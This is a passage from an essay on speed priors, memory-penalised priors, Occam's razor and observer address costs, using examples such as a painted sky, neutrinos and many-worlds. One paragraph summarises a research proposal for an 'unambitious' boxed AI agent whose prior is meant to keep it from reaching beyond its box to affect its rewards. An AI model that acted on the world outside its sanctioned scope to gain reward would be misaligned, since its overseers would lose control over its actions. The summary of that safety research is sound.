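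A predictor using this prior could still learn some patterns. On data that a program $p$ prints, its total loss is at most $|p|+s$ bits. If $p$ only needs to count the $n$ observations so far, $s$ is about $\log_2 n$, and the bound is much like that of $S_{Kt}$. If $p$ has to store everything it has printed, $s$ grows as fast as the data, which makes the bound useless.

### The painted sky

*Pascal's Mugging* raised the possibility that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, and the reason it considered was that a machine computing the backdrop would need less memory. In the sky survey, the law program uses $2^{300}$ bits of memory and the backdrop program uses about a million. The backdrop is therefore more probable under the KS prior, by a factor of roughly $2^{2^{300}}$.

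Recomputing reduces the memory needed to simulate the galaxies, but still leaves them overwhelmingly less probable than a recording of one person's whole life. Suppose the laws of physics worked like the grid, with one step for each Planck time, about $5\times10^{-44}$ seconds. The universe would have run for roughly $10^{61}$ steps, and a program that worked backwards would need on the order of $10^{62}$ or $10^{63}$ bits, compared with Lloyd's $10^{90}$. The recording would need only $10^{18}$ bits, by the earlier guess.

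The program that uses less memory also changes what the hypothesis implies about ordinary objects. It never holds a whole galaxy, or a whole moment of history, in memory. It computes the state of part of a star when the output depends on it, erases the result, and computes it again when it is next needed. Nothing in memory would correspond to a chair in an empty room until somebody looked. A charge for memory strongly favours a program like this over one that keeps the chair in storage, even if both print the same observations. It is unclear whether we should call the chair unreal in such a world, since the program computes the relevant parts of the chair's history many times but never holds the whole chair at once.

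How well the recording does depends on whether we count the program's own storage. These are the costs in bits, using the invented figures from the sky survey:

| Hypothesis | Working memory only | KS: program length plus memory | Program length charged twice, plus memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | $2^{300}$ | $2^{300}+1{,}000$ | $2^{300}+2{,}000$ |
| Backdrop | 1,048,576 | 1,049,776 | 1,050,976 |
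| Recording | 32 | 1,000,032 | 2,000,032 |

If only working memory counts, the recording wins easily and we would learn nothing from the survey, just as we would learn nothing if only running time counted. If we add the program's own storage to its working memory, we get KS, and the recording still wins, by 49,744 bits. But if we start with the usual weight of $2^{-|p|}$ and then penalize all storage, including the program's, each bit of the program counts twice, as it does under Schmidhuber's prior, and the backdrop wins by 949,056 bits.

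The recording's lead under KS depends heavily on the assumption that the backdrop program holds the whole picture in memory. A program that painted one patch of sky at a time might need 100 more bits of text but only 10,000 bits of memory (these figures are also invented). Its total would be 11,300 bits, making it far more probable than either of the others.

We could also set a limit on memory and charge nothing below it. A limit of $2^{30}$ bits would rule out the law, and the backdrop would beat the recording by 998,800 bits. *Space-bounded online Kolmogorov complexity is additive* (2025) studies measures with this kind of limit, which give the length of the shortest program that produces a string within a fixed amount of memory. Mathematicians find memory limits easier to study than time limits. *Inequalities for space-bounded Kolmogorov complexity* (2020) explains that time limits immediately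 lead to the P versus NP problem, the unsolved question of whether every problem with quickly checkable solutions can also be solved quickly.

### Adding up quantum paths one at a time

Simulating quantum physics seems to need a vast amount of time, but it doesn't need a vast amount of memory. A quantum state takes exponentially many numbers to write down, but a program can work out what a quantum system will do without ever writing down its state. In the 1990s, the computer scientists Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani showed that an ordinary computer can simulate any quantum computation using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the computation.

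The method uses amplitudes, numbers that can be positive, negative or complex. The squared size of an outcome's amplitude is the probability of observing that outcome. A quantum computation is a series of $m$ operations, or gates, $G_1,\dots,G_m$. A path through the computation picks one string of 0s and 1s after each gate. We multiply the amplitudes along each path and add up the products for all the paths that end in the outcome $x$:

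$$A(x)=\sum_{y_1,\dots,y_{m-1}}G_m(x,y_{m-1})\cdots G_2(y_2,y_1)\,G_1(y_1,0)$$

Here $G(y,z)$ is the amplitude with which a gate turns $z$ into $y$, and 0 stands for the starting string.

The Hadamard gate, for example, turns a 0 into a 0 or a 1, with an amplitude of $1/\sqrt2$ for each. It does the same to a 1, except that the amplitude for staying a 1 is $-1/\sqrt2$. If a qubit starts at 0 and goes through this gate twice, two paths end in 1. The path through 0 contributes 1/2 and the path through 1 contributes −1/2, so they cancel, and measuring the qubit never gives a 1. The two paths that end in 0 contribute 1/2 each, for a total amplitude of 1. A program can compute the product of the amplitudes along one path, add it to a running total, erase it and go on to the next. To get the probability of a larger event, such as the first of many qubits being 0, it adds up the squared sizes of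 the amplitudes for the outcomes in that event, again one at a time.

*Simulating Quantum Computations on Classical Machines* (2023) gives a simulation of $n$ qubits and $m$ gates whose memory is proportional to $m+n$ and whose running time is proportional to $4^m$. With 300 qubits and 300,000 gates, the simulation takes a few hundred thousand bits, up to a constant factor, and about $2^{600{,}000}$ steps. *Feynman-path type simulation using stabilizer projector decomposition of unitaries* (2020) describes a better method that splits the computation in half, then each half in half, and so on. Its memory grows like $n\log d$, where $d$ is the number of layers of gates. If the 300,000 gates form 1,000 layers, the memory is about 3,000 bits and the time falls to something like $2^{3000}$ steps.

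Adding up paths saves memory on real computers too. In tests reported by *Bidirectional Path Integral Monte Carlo Simulation of Quantum Circuits* (2026), a program that stores the state used 109 mebibytes for 5 qubits and 217 for 20, while a program that adds up paths used 1.2 and 2.0. Most of the 109 must be fixed overhead, since the state of 5 qubits is only 32 numbers. *Space-Efficient Simulation of Quantum Computers* (2008) suggests combining the methods by storing the state until memory runs out and adding up paths from there.

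Predicting observations does not require the exponential memory needed to store a wavefunction. If we treat the visible universe as a computation on Lloyd's estimate of $10^{90}$ bits, with at most $10^{120}$ layers, the method of repeated halving needs roughly $4\times10^{92}$ bits. Storing the full state would take $2^{10^{90}}$ numbers.

Whether a charge for memory is gentler than one for time depends on whether we take the logarithm of the memory, as $S_{Kt}$ does with time. If we do, the quantum universe's memory adds about 308 bits, whereas its running time on an ordinary machine added at least $10^{80}$. But KS takes no logarithm and charges for all $4\times10^{92}$ bits, so the quantum universe does no better under KS than under $S_{Kt}$. Allender and colleagues prove that, for any data, Levin complexity is at most a constant times KS, because a limit on memory also limits running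 time. In the sky survey, even charging for the logarithm of memory would still favour the backdrop, at 1,220 bits, over the law and its galaxies, at 1,300.

### Has anyone defended a memory-only prior?

No one seems to have argued in detail that a prior should penalise only memory use because hypotheses that need less memory are more likely to be true. People have favoured low memory use for other reasons.

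Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, use a prior based on limited memory to make a theoretical AI agent safer. The agent works in a sealed room with a human operator who gives it rewards, and it cares only about the rewards it gets before the door opens. The prior favours models in which the outside world stays frozen until then, which is meant to make the agent believe that changing the outside world cannot affect those rewards. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version, assumes that modelling a larger system takes more memory. A severe enough penalty on memory would then steer the agent away from models in which its actions affect the outside world and, through it, its rewards. The bias that produces the painted sky is useful here, but the argument concerns how the agent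 would behave and gives us no reason to think that the sky is painted.

Gu, Wiesner and colleagues (2011), in *Occam's Quantum Razor*, come closer to treating memory as the measure of simplicity. If two models make the same predictions, they prefer the one that needs less information about the past. Suppose a box contains two switches. At each step it prints 0 or 1 depending on whether the switches match, then flips one of them at random. A model that tracks both switches stores two bits. Either flip changes whether the switches match, so the output alternates between 0 and 1, and a model that remembers only the last digit needs one bit. Gu and colleagues point out that whatever produces the output must store at least as much as the smallest model that predicts it equally well. This sets a minimum for the real mechanism's memory, but it does not make a mechanism that uses the minimum more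 probable than one that uses more.

The minimum memory also depends on the kind of machine. For example, a coin in a box might have a 40% chance of turning over each time somebody shakes the box. An ordinary model must store one bit, the coin's current face. A quantum model can store the two faces as overlapping states, and Gu and colleagues calculate that it needs less than a tenth of a bit per coin when many coins share the storage. Changing the machine can even reverse a ranking by memory. *The Ambiguity of Simplicity* (2016) compares chains of magnetic spins at different temperatures and finds pairs in which one chain needs less memory on an ordinary machine and the other needs less on a quantum one.

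## Is a theory less probable because it posits more things?

Philosophers have long argued about whether it counts against a theory that far more things exist according to it than according to a rival that explains the same facts. Occam's razor could apply to the number of laws, kinds of thing or individual things. In the sky survey, the galaxies follow laws we already know and contain the same kinds of thing as our own galaxy, so their number is a problem for the law hypothesis only if we count individual stars.

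The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes elegance, the simplicity of a theory's statements, from parsimony, which concerns the things the theory posits. Parsimony can be qualitative, meaning fewer kinds of thing, or quantitative, meaning fewer individual things. The encyclopedia reports that philosophers have made more progress in justifying elegance than parsimony. Program length is closer to elegance.

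### Seventeen million neutrinos

In his 1973 book *Counterfactuals*, the philosopher David Lewis accepted qualitative parsimony but saw "no presumption whatever in favour of quantitative parsimony". This suited his belief that every possible world is real, because he argued that these worlds were only more things of a kind we already accept.

*Quantitative Parsimony* (Nolan 1997) defended the opposite view with cases from the history of science. In the 1920s and 1930s, beta decay, in which an atomic nucleus emits an electron, puzzled physicists. Some energy and half a unit of spin, a fixed quantity that each particle carries, went missing. Niels Bohr was willing to give up the conservation of energy. Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen particle carried off the missing amounts, and Enrico Fermi developed this into the theory of the neutrino.

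Two unseen particles with a quarter unit of spin each, or seventeen million with a tiny share each, would also have explained the measurements. Pauli once mentioned in passing that there might be more than one particle, but neither he nor Fermi seems to have taken such theories seriously. Nolan points out that if the theories were equally good, they should have suspended judgement about the number of particles, but they did not. They also could not have dismissed the extra particles as playing no part in the explanation, because each would carry some of the missing energy.

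Nolan thinks we should count the things of each kind separately, because many philosophers believe that numbers and sets exist, and there are infinitely many of those, so a few million neutrinos would make no difference to a single total. He also notes that thirty extra things hardly matter if we already accept billions, but matter a good deal if we accept only one. A penalty of one bit per doubling would have this effect, adding about five bits when we go from one thing to thirty-one and almost nothing when we go from a billion to a billion and thirty.

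Program length explains part of the preference for one neutrino. A program for the theory has to state the number of neutrinos, and a number like 17,348,912 takes about 24 bits. But a program can write a googol as $10^{100}$, which takes far fewer bits than its size suggests. On some machines, a theory with a googol neutrinos per decay would therefore have a shorter program than one with 17,348,912, so anyone who finds the googol theory worse is judging it by the number of particles rather than by program length.

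### Number or unexplained detail?

Nolan had no general explanation of why fewer things should be better. Baker (2003), in *Quantitative Parsimony and Explanatory Power*, offered one for cases like the neutrino, where identical things each contribute a share of some total. If every beta decay emitted ten neutrinos with a spin of 1/20 each, we would need to explain why no experiment has ever found 1/20 or 9/20 of a unit of spin missing, as would happen if only one or nine of them escaped. We could add a law that these neutrinos always come in groups of ten, but we would need to explain the law. The one-neutrino hypothesis needs no such explanation.

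Baker also changes the example so that this advantage disappears. Suppose physicists already had good reason to believe in two kinds of undetectable particle, one with a spin of 1/2 and one with a spin of 1/20. Beta decay could then emit either one spin-1/2 particle or ten spin-1/20 particles. Since the spin-1/20 particles exist in any case, it is equally puzzling under both hypotheses that smaller amounts of spin never go missing. Baker expects us to have a much weaker preference for the single particle in this case, if any. The numbers are still one and ten, so most of the original preference must have come from the unexplained detail.

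Jansson and Tallant (2017), in *Quantitative Parsimony: Probably for the Better*, turn this into an argument about probability. Let $H_1$ be the hypothesis of one neutrino and $H_2$ the hypothesis of two, and suppose $H_2$ is no more probable than $H_1$ to begin with. To fit the evidence as well as $H_1$ does, $H_2$ needs an extra assumption $A$ about why nobody has seen the two particles separately. Then

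$$P(H_2\text{ and }A)=P(H_2)\,P(A\mid H_2)\le P(H_2)\le P(H_1)$$

If $A$ has a probability of 1/8 given $H_2$, the two-neutrino theory loses three bits. If we had independent reasons to think $A$ was 90% likely, it would lose only 0.15 bits. The penalty is for assuming $A$, and it can be close to zero however many particles the theory posits.

Their argument also covers a case that Baker's does not. Two volumes of hydrogen and one of oxygen combine to make two volumes of steam. Amedeo Avogadro assumed that equal volumes of gas contain equal numbers of molecules, so each oxygen molecule had to split between two molecules of water. Two atoms per molecule of hydrogen or oxygen is the smallest number that allows this, but four would also work, and so would eight thousand. With two atoms per molecule, the reaction could have produced two volumes of H₂O or one of H₄O₂. With four, it could have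 produced four volumes, two or one. If the possible results are equally likely, the actual result had a probability of 1/2 with two atoms per molecule and 1/3 with four. This favors two atoms by only 0.58 bits, and it depends on treating the results as equally likely, so it hardly accounts for a strong preference.

The discovery of Neptune is a clearer case. Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and astronomers looked for one unseen planet, although two or more could have caused the same motion. Two planets would have needed masses and orbits that happened to produce the same pull as one. Suppose a planet's mass and the six numbers that describe its orbit and position take ten bits each. Then each planet adds 70 bits to the program. The one-planet explanation wasn't a mistake, even though astronomers have since found thousands of small bodies beyond Neptune. A theory that allowed for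 such bodies without specifying them would have been no less probable in 1846.

Read the Sequences gives a similar example, in which two friends try to explain an amazing billiards shot. One proposes ten specific collisions and the other five. The ten-collision theory is less probable because every collision has to happen just as described. By contrast, a room at 22°C has vastly more possible arrangements of its air molecules than the same room at 20°C, but that is no reason to distrust a thermometer that reads 22. Nearly all the arrangements produce the same reading, so the explanation doesn't have to specify one.

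A rule that minimized the total number of things would also have strange consequences. Jansson and Tallant imagine that scientists agree the universe will end in a collapse. The rule would favor an earlier collapse, which would leave time for fewer beta decays and therefore produce fewer neutrinos, but this gives us no reason to expect one. They quote the philosopher of physics David Wallace, who observes that physicists don't regard a cosmological theory as less likely because it has more galaxies. Jansson and Tallant's own rule compares only rival explanations of the same fact within a shared body of background theory, so it gives little guidance on the painted-backdrop hypothesis, which contradicts most of the background theory that astronomers share.

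They also don't claim that the simplest hypothesis is more probable than all its rivals combined. If we gave $n$ neutrinos a prior of $1/(n(n+1))$, one neutrino would have a probability of 1/2. That is three times the probability of two neutrinos, but only equal to the combined probability of all the larger numbers.

### Did astronomy refute a penalty for size?

Yudkowsky's historical example against penalizing size is that people used Occam's razor to argue against distant galaxies. He does not name anyone who did so, and the best-known objections to distant galaxies were about measurements.

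In a public debate in 1920, the astronomer Harlow Shapley argued that the spiral nebulae were not separate galaxies. His colleague Adriaan van Maanen had apparently measured them rotating, and if they were very far away, their outer parts would have had to move impossibly fast. A star that flared up in the Andromeda nebula in 1885 would also have been implausibly bright at such a distance. Van Maanen's measurements turned out to be wrong, and the star was a supernova, a type of explosion that astronomers did not yet understand. Edwin Hubble later found pulsating stars in Andromeda, worked out their true brightness from their pulsations, and calculated that they lay far outside our galaxy. Shapley did not object to large sizes in general, since his own estimate of the Milky Way's width was about three times too large.

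Tycho Brahe is a better example for Yudkowsky, because he did treat size as an objection, and he was wrong. If the Earth moved around the sun, the nearer stars should have appeared to shift during the year, unless they were extremely far away. Brahe couldn't detect any shift, and he thought the empty space that Copernicus's theory needed was absurdly large.

But a fair test would include large universes that people were right to reject. In the 1950s, some cosmologists defended the steady state theory, in which the universe has existed forever and new galaxies keep forming. The discovery of leftover radiation from a hot early universe counted heavily against it. On a smaller scale, Urbain Le Verrier, who had helped to find Neptune, suggested that an unseen planet or a group of asteroids was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Einstein later explained the disturbance with a new theory of gravity and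 no extra bodies. The list of successful enlargements is also biased, because the known universe was likely to grow as telescopes improved. Better telescopes reveal objects that were too faint to see before and seldom show that known galaxies don't exist.

How fast the penalty grows matters too. Suppose it is one bit for each doubling of the number of galaxies. Going from one galaxy to a hundred billion then adds 37 bits, which 37 independent observations, each twice as likely if the nebulae were distant, would have offset. A gram of hydrogen contains about $6\times10^{23}$ atoms, and at the same rate the penalty for believing in them all is only 79 bits. At one bit per atom, people could never gather enough evidence to offset the penalty. The history of science is a good argument against a penalty proportional to the number of things, whereas a logarithmic penalty would have delayed some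 discoveries without preventing them.

History also can't settle the cases in which a small penalty matters most, where two hypotheses will always predict the same observations. Brahe's opponents and the supporters of distant galaxies won because evidence eventually favoured them, but no later discovery can show which of two such hypotheses is right.

### The spaceship beyond the horizon

In an example from Yudkowsky, we watch a spaceship leave at nearly the speed of light. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, the ship will eventually cross a horizon beyond which no signal from it can ever reach us. We will observe the same things whether the ship carries on or vanishes at the moment it crosses, but there are fewer particles in the universe if it vanishes.

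Yudkowsky thinks we should believe that a spaceship continues to exist after it crosses our cosmological horizon, because the laws that hold everywhere we have looked imply that it does. A theory in which the ship vanished would need an extra law. That law would have to specify whose horizon counts, since every observer has a different one, and the people on the ship would not notice anything special when they crossed ours.

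Suppose the vanishing law takes 50 bits (an invented figure). Under the universal prior, the ship is then $2^{50}$ times as likely to carry on as to vanish. A speed prior does not obviously change this. A ship of a thousand tonnes has about $10^{33}$ particles, out of $10^{80}$ in the visible universe. If the running time grows in proportion to the number of particles, deleting the ship changes the logarithm of the running time by much less than a trillionth of a bit. Deleting all the galaxies except our own would save at most about 37 bits, which is still less than the law costs. A charge for memory gives the ship no reason to vanish either, because the program must already have enough memory to hold it before it crosses. (It would be different if the universe kept growing in complexity and needed the space again.)

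So someone can penalize computation and still believe that the ship exists. That belief would be hard to defend only if each particle added its own penalty, or if the penalty for computation were much heavier than the one in $S_{Kt}$.

### The cost of finding the data

Program length also penalizes size, though indirectly. To print someone's observations, a program must compute a universe and then specify where in it those observations are. The bits that specify the location are the address cost. In the earlier example of the goddess Beatriz, the 175 bits that picked out one person among the stars were an address.

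If there are $N$ places and nothing makes one easier to describe than another, an address takes about $\log_2N$ bits. The total length of the program is then

$$L_{\text{laws}}+\log_2N$$

where $L_{\text{laws}}$ includes the starting condition and the instructions for reading out data. Yudkowsky's lottery illustrates the same point. "Someone will win" needs no address, but a program that predicts that Fred Smith will win must pick him out of a million ticket holders, which takes about 20 bits. If Fred then wins ten lotteries in a row, the hypothesis of a fair lottery loses about 200 bits. A hypothesis that rigs every draw in his favour needs to name him only once.

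In the sky survey, the law program's 1,000 bits must include the address of the telescope. Suppose 701 of them state everything else. The remaining 299 can pick out one of $10^{90}$ places. If we enlarge the universe and leave its laws alone, the address gets longer:

| Places in the universe | Address (bits) | Law program (bits) | Lead over the 1,200-bit backdrop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{90}$ | 299 | 1,000 | 200 |
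| $10^{99}$ | 329 | 1,030 | 170 |
| $10^{150}$ | 498 | 1,199 | 1 |
| $10^{180}$ | 598 | 1,299 | −99 |

Making a universe a billion times larger adds 30 bits to the address, so a large enough universe is less probable than the painted backdrop, even under the universal prior. The address grows by one bit each time the universe doubles in size, the same rate at which $S_{Kt}$ penalizes running time. But the address length depends on the number of places, not the number of steps, so laws a billion times harder to compute would not lengthen it in a universe of the same size.

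The address can also be much shorter than $\log_2N$ bits. A description that uses a landmark, such as "the planet nearest the brightest star", may take fewer bits than a set of coordinates. If exactly the same data appear at $M$ of the $N$ places, there are $M$ programs that print them, and their combined weight is the same as if the address took $\log_2(N/M)$ bits. Doubling the size of a universe does not change this combined weight if it also doubles the number of copies.

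Hutter argues in *Observer localization in multiverse theories* that a theory of everything becomes useless if it leaves out the observer's location. Theories have described larger and larger worlds, in which humans occupy less and less special places. If a theory says only that the world contains everything imaginable, we can't use it to predict anything about what we will see. Hutter calls such theories "theories of nothing" and says that including the observer's location is necessary and sufficient to avoid them.

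For example, a program of perhaps 100 bits could print every string of a million bits, including the sky survey and every other possible survey. Specifying which one we have takes another million bits. The total is 1,000,100 bits, slightly longer than the recording and 999,100 bits longer than the law. The program also gives no prediction for the next night, since a list of longer strings would include every possible sky for that night.

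Addresses in time work the same way. Bennett (2018), in *Occam’s Razor, Boltzmann’s Brain and Wigner’s Friend*, considers a system of $n$ bits that follows a simple law from a simple starting state. Early on, the shortest way to describe its present state may be to simulate its real history. But if the system runs for long enough after reaching equilibrium, simulation is no longer shorter, because the program must specify the exact number of steps, which takes about $n$ bits. Storing the state directly also takes about $n$ bits, so program length no longer makes the real history more plausible than a stored copy of the state.

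Bennett relates this to Boltzmann brains, which are brains that form by chance, with false memories, in a universe at equilibrium. If such a universe lasts long enough, these brains vastly outnumber brains with a real past. He argues that people in a universe with this future have to assume, without support from observation, that they live unusually early in its history.

An address cost gives a reason to assume that we are not Boltzmann brains. Suppose all the times that take $b$ bits to state share a weight of $1/(b(b+1))$ equally. If only one moment in $R$ contains a chance copy of our experiences, all the copies together have a weight of about $1/R$. An early moment that takes 200 bits to state has a weight of about $2^{-215}$, which is far more than the copies have if $R$ is much larger than $2^{215}$. $R$ should be that large, because a whole brain forming by chance is far rarer than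 one moment in $2^{215}$. However, this argument depends on numbering the moments from the beginning. Someone who gave every moment in a very long history the same probability would still expect to be a Boltzmann brain.

Wei Dai and the computer scientist Hal Finney helped to develop a general proposal of this kind, which weights each observer's experience by the universal prior and includes the observer's address in the description. If one person's address is ten bits shorter than another's because she lives beside an obvious landmark, her experience gets about a thousand times the weight. It is hard to see why living near a landmark should make anyone's experiences more probable. But if we ignored addresses, a program that printed every possible experience would explain them all.

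### Counting many worlds

Quantum mechanics describes a system with a wavefunction, which can combine several possible outcomes of a measurement. On the collapse view, a measurement leaves only one of them. On the many-worlds view, the wavefunction keeps following its usual law and every outcome happens, each in a separate branch with its own copy of the experimenter. The many-worlds view has simpler laws but posits an enormous number of extra things.

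George Levy relayed a philosophy professor's objection to it in December 2000, on the email list where Dai and Schmidhuber discussed their priors. The professor held that Occam's razor is traditionally used to simplify the object, not the theory behind it, so it could not justify a simple theory with such a large object. Levy replied that astronomy had kept enlarging the world, and that people should be clear about which razor they mean. Another member, Marchal, called the razor for objects "substantial" and the one for theories "conceptual". He added that someone who applies the razor to objects still needs to explain how collapse happens.

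The philosophers' principles also conflict. For Lewis, extra branches don't count against a theory if they contain only familiar kinds of thing. Nolan would count them against it if everything else were equal, but the collapse view adds a law, so everything else isn't equal. *Do Not Revise Ockham's Razor Without Necessity* (Baron and Tallant 2018) discusses a thesis called Free Derivatives, according to which only fundamental things count against a theory. If the wavefunction is fundamental and the branches derive from it, then on this thesis the branches don't count.

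Yudkowsky thinks that objecting to many-worlds because of its number of worlds is a plain mistake in probability theory, since the many-worlds program computes the worlds without listing them. But the program does have to specify which branch contains our observations. Suppose we make 1,000 quantum measurements, each with two equally likely outcomes. The many-worlds program needs 1,000 bits to specify the branch with the results we observed. On the collapse view, those results occurred by chance, with probability $2^{-1000}$, which is also a penalty of 1,000 bits. The number of worlds therefore adds no further penalty to many-worlds.

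This works only if the addresses have the right lengths. An outcome with a probability of 1/8 must have a three-bit address, even when there are only two possible outcomes. If the program numbered the branches and treated them equally, it would predict even odds for every measurement with two outcomes, which experiments contradict. It therefore needs a rule that ties the length of a branch's address to the squared size of its amplitude. A collapse program needs much the same rule to choose an outcome, plus an instruction to erase the rest. The advantage of many worlds under the universal prior may therefore be only as large as that instruction. The advantage could disappear on some machines, because a many-worlds program also needs instructions for following a single branch and reading out its observations.

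The erasing matters much more if running time counts against a theory, since it can save a huge amount of computation. Yudkowsky grants that many worlds takes more computing than collapse, though he notes that simulating any version of quantum mechanics takes an exponential amount of computation. Suppose collapse never lets more than 10,000 particles form a single quantum system (an invented limit). An ordinary computer could then treat the visible universe as $10^{76}$ separate groups and spend about $2^{10{,}000}$ steps on each. The penalty under $S_{Kt}$ would be around 10,250 bits, compared with at least $10^{80}$ for the uncollapsed universe. Collapse would be overwhelmingly more probable, even if its rule took thousands of bits to write.

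On a quantum computer, the uncollapsed universe has a penalty of only about 400 bits, so a collapse rule could save no more than that. If the rule took more bits to specify than it saved, many worlds would be more probable. Physicists could also test a strict limit of 10,000 particles, because larger objects would never show quantum interference. If they found interference above the limit, that version of collapse would be false, whichever prior we started with.

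## Are computing costs facts about the world or limits on the reasoner?

Collapse would save an enormous amount of computation, but that makes it more probable only if computation had something to do with which universe exists. Perhaps a process with limited resources produced our universe, in which case universes that take little computation are more common. People also penalise hypotheses for running time and memory because they have limited resources for making their own predictions. That is a good reason to use hypotheses that are quick to compute, but it doesn't make those hypotheses more likely to be true.

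### A programmer with limited resources

Schmidhuber penalises running time because of a claim about the world. He thinks the postulate behind his speed prior reflects the "constraints of whoever calculated our universe", who may have done so as a by-product of a search for something else.

Schmidhuber argues that if our universe was drawn at random from a prior, we have to ask where the random bits came from, and random strings have no compact explanation. We can avoid the question by supposing that a computer runs every program, but then a real computation takes place, and it takes time. A sensible programmer would use FAST, the most efficient method. Observers inside one of these universes know that the programmer had the resources to run at least the phase that computes them, but not how many more phases the programmer will run. Schmidhuber thinks they should suppose that anything that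 takes $n$ times the resources is $n$ times less likely.

That last step is the weakest, because we know nothing about how scarce computing resources are in the programmer's world. A probability that fell as $1/\sqrt t$ or $1/t^2$ would fit the same idea of limited resources but penalize running time very differently. The argument also includes no evidence that anyone computes the universe, so even a sympathetic reader has reason for some doubt.

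Even a little doubt about the speed prior matters a great deal. Suppose an astronomer is 99.9% sure that our universe came from the speed prior $S_{Kt}$, and gives the remaining 0.1% to the universal prior. In the sky survey, the law hypothesis then has a weight of at least $0.001\times2^{-1000}$, or about $2^{-1010}$, while the backdrop has about $2^{-1210}$, ignoring the constants that make each prior total 1. The law is still ahead by a factor of $2^{200}$. The universal prior gave the survey a far higher probability than $S_{Kt}$ did, so the survey is evidence against such a tight limit on computing. To prefer the backdrop, the astronomer would need to give the universal prior a probability below about $2^{-230}$.

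### Using a hypothesis without believing it

An engineer who designs a bridge calculates the loads with Newton's laws. She knows the laws are false, since they get Mercury's orbit slightly wrong and relativity gets it right. But relativity would change her figures by only about one part in a billion, while the strength of the steel is uncertain by several per cent, and the relativistic calculation would take far more work. If she later moves to satellite navigation, she will need relativity, because without it the satellites' clocks would put positions out by about eleven kilometres a day. Her beliefs about physics don't have to change when she switches theories, because she switches on account of small errors mattering more in her new work.

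To find a ship's position, navigators similarly treat the stars as points on a huge sphere around the Earth, much like the painted backdrop. They can do this while still believing that the stars lie at different distances.

Some forum writers take this view of speed priors. They think the universal prior gives the right answer and a speed prior is a convenient substitute for people with limited computing power. They still face Neth's dilemma, since a usable substitute may lose the guarantee of convergence. One of them tried to derive the right penalty by weighing the value of accurate predictions against the time needed to compute them. He got stuck on some very rare worst cases and wasn't sure how to reason about the average case instead.

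*Against Occam's Razor* goes further and bases the prior itself on convenience. Its "lazy prior" favours whichever model is easiest to work with, measured in hours of work or money rather than steps of computation. If mathematicians have powerful tools for one theory and none for its rival, the lazy prior may favour the first even if it is more complex. According to the post, Occam's razor works mainly because simple models tend to be easy to work with, and people can try many easy models quickly.

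In the comments, one reader objects that this confuses the probability of a model with the decision to use it. The reader would calculate probabilities from something like the universal prior and consider convenience only when choosing a model. The post's author grants that the lazy prior mostly encodes usefulness, but sees nothing wrong with that, because the choice of a prior is subjective anyway. This reply works only if nobody treats the result as a degree of belief. The author also remarks that running time matters less to the lazy prior now that computers are cheap. If the prior expressed degrees of belief, the fall in computer prices would have made distant galaxies more likely to exist.

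The reader came to like the lazy prior as a shortcut. If we only want to choose a model to use, we can score each one by its probability times its convenience, and it may be easier to estimate the product directly. Suppose model A has a probability of 1% and is 200 times as convenient as model B, which has a probability of 99%. The scores are 2 and 0.99, so we use A, though it would be foolish to bet at two to one that A is true. But the shortcut fails for the engineer who uses Newton's laws to design a bridge. Those laws have practically no chance of being exactly true, so their score is close to zero however convenient they are. She can use them because she can work out from a better theory how small their errors will be.

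Convenience is also an easy criterion to abuse. The same reader points out that people find witchcraft a natural explanation, so someone could use the lazy prior to blame a witch for almost anything.

Limited computing power can properly affect belief in one way, by leaving the reasoner unsure what a program prints. Nobody could run the law program for $2^{400}$ steps, so astronomers would have to judge from approximate calculations whether it prints the survey. If these left one chance in a thousand that the output matches, the law would lose about ten bits. That loss would shrink as the approximations improved, but the 400-bit penalty under $S_{Kt}$ would remain even if somebody proved that the output matched.

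### A deadline or a gradual charge

Computer scientists usually represent limited computing time by a deadline, as in the time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity $K^t(x)$, the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t$ steps. Extending the deadline never increases this length, which eventually reaches $K(x)$. If the three programs for the sky survey were the best available, $K^t$ would be 1,000,000 bits with a deadline of $2^{20}$ steps, 1,200 bits from $2^{30}$ steps onwards, and 1,000 bits from $2^{400}$. Levin complexity instead applies a penalty that grows gradually with running time. It is the smallest value of $K^t(x)+\log_2t$ over all deadlines, which here is 1,230 bits.

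A fixed deadline suits someone who needs a forecast by six o'clock and gains nothing from having it earlier. It is less suitable for someone who rents a computer by the hour, because twice the time costs twice as much. For the same reason, a penalty based on the logarithm of the running time is too small for that person. The logarithmic penalty comes from Levin search, so it makes most sense for people who are still looking for a hypothesis.

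We can also define a version of the universal prior with a time limit. We feed coin flips to the machine, stop it after $t$ steps, and see what it has printed. Goldberg and colleagues call the resulting probabilities the time-bounded universal distribution. In theoretical work, $t$ is usually a polynomial in the length of the data, so longer data get more time.

### Fast programs that nobody can find

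A speed prior makes a hypothesis less probable the longer it takes to run. But a reasoner also has to find the hypothesis, which can take much longer than running it, and modern cryptography depends on this difference.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse. A polynomial-time program computes $f(x)$ from $x$, but a polynomial-time algorithm that receives only $f(x)$, for a random $x$ of $n$ bits, almost never finds an input that gives this output, even if it may toss coins. "Almost never" means that for every polynomial $p$, the algorithm's chance of success is below $1/p(n)$ once $n$ is large enough. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, since nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product, though a large quantum computer could do it. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P and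 NP are different.

If one-way functions exist, so do secure pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. Levin points out in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that such a string can't be random in Kolmogorov's sense, but that checking this, for example by searching through all the seeds, takes an unrealistic amount of time.

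Suppose a 1,000-bit program, which includes a 256-bit seed, takes $2^{40}$ steps to print a million bits that no efficient test can tell from coin tosses. The universal prior would lose at most 1,000 bits on them and $S_{Kt}$ at most 1,040, so either would soon predict almost perfectly. An efficient predictor would get about half a million bits wrong, because one that did noticeably better than guessing would be such a test. A computer that tried $10^{18}$ seeds a second would need about $10^{59}$ seconds to try them all, far longer than the age of the universe.

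Penalizing running time does not always make the universal prior usable by a finite reasoner. Filan and colleagues showed that an algorithm can approximate Schmidhuber's prior in polynomial time on data from a fast program. But their result treats the length of that program as fixed, so the time needed to try every seed counts as a constant.

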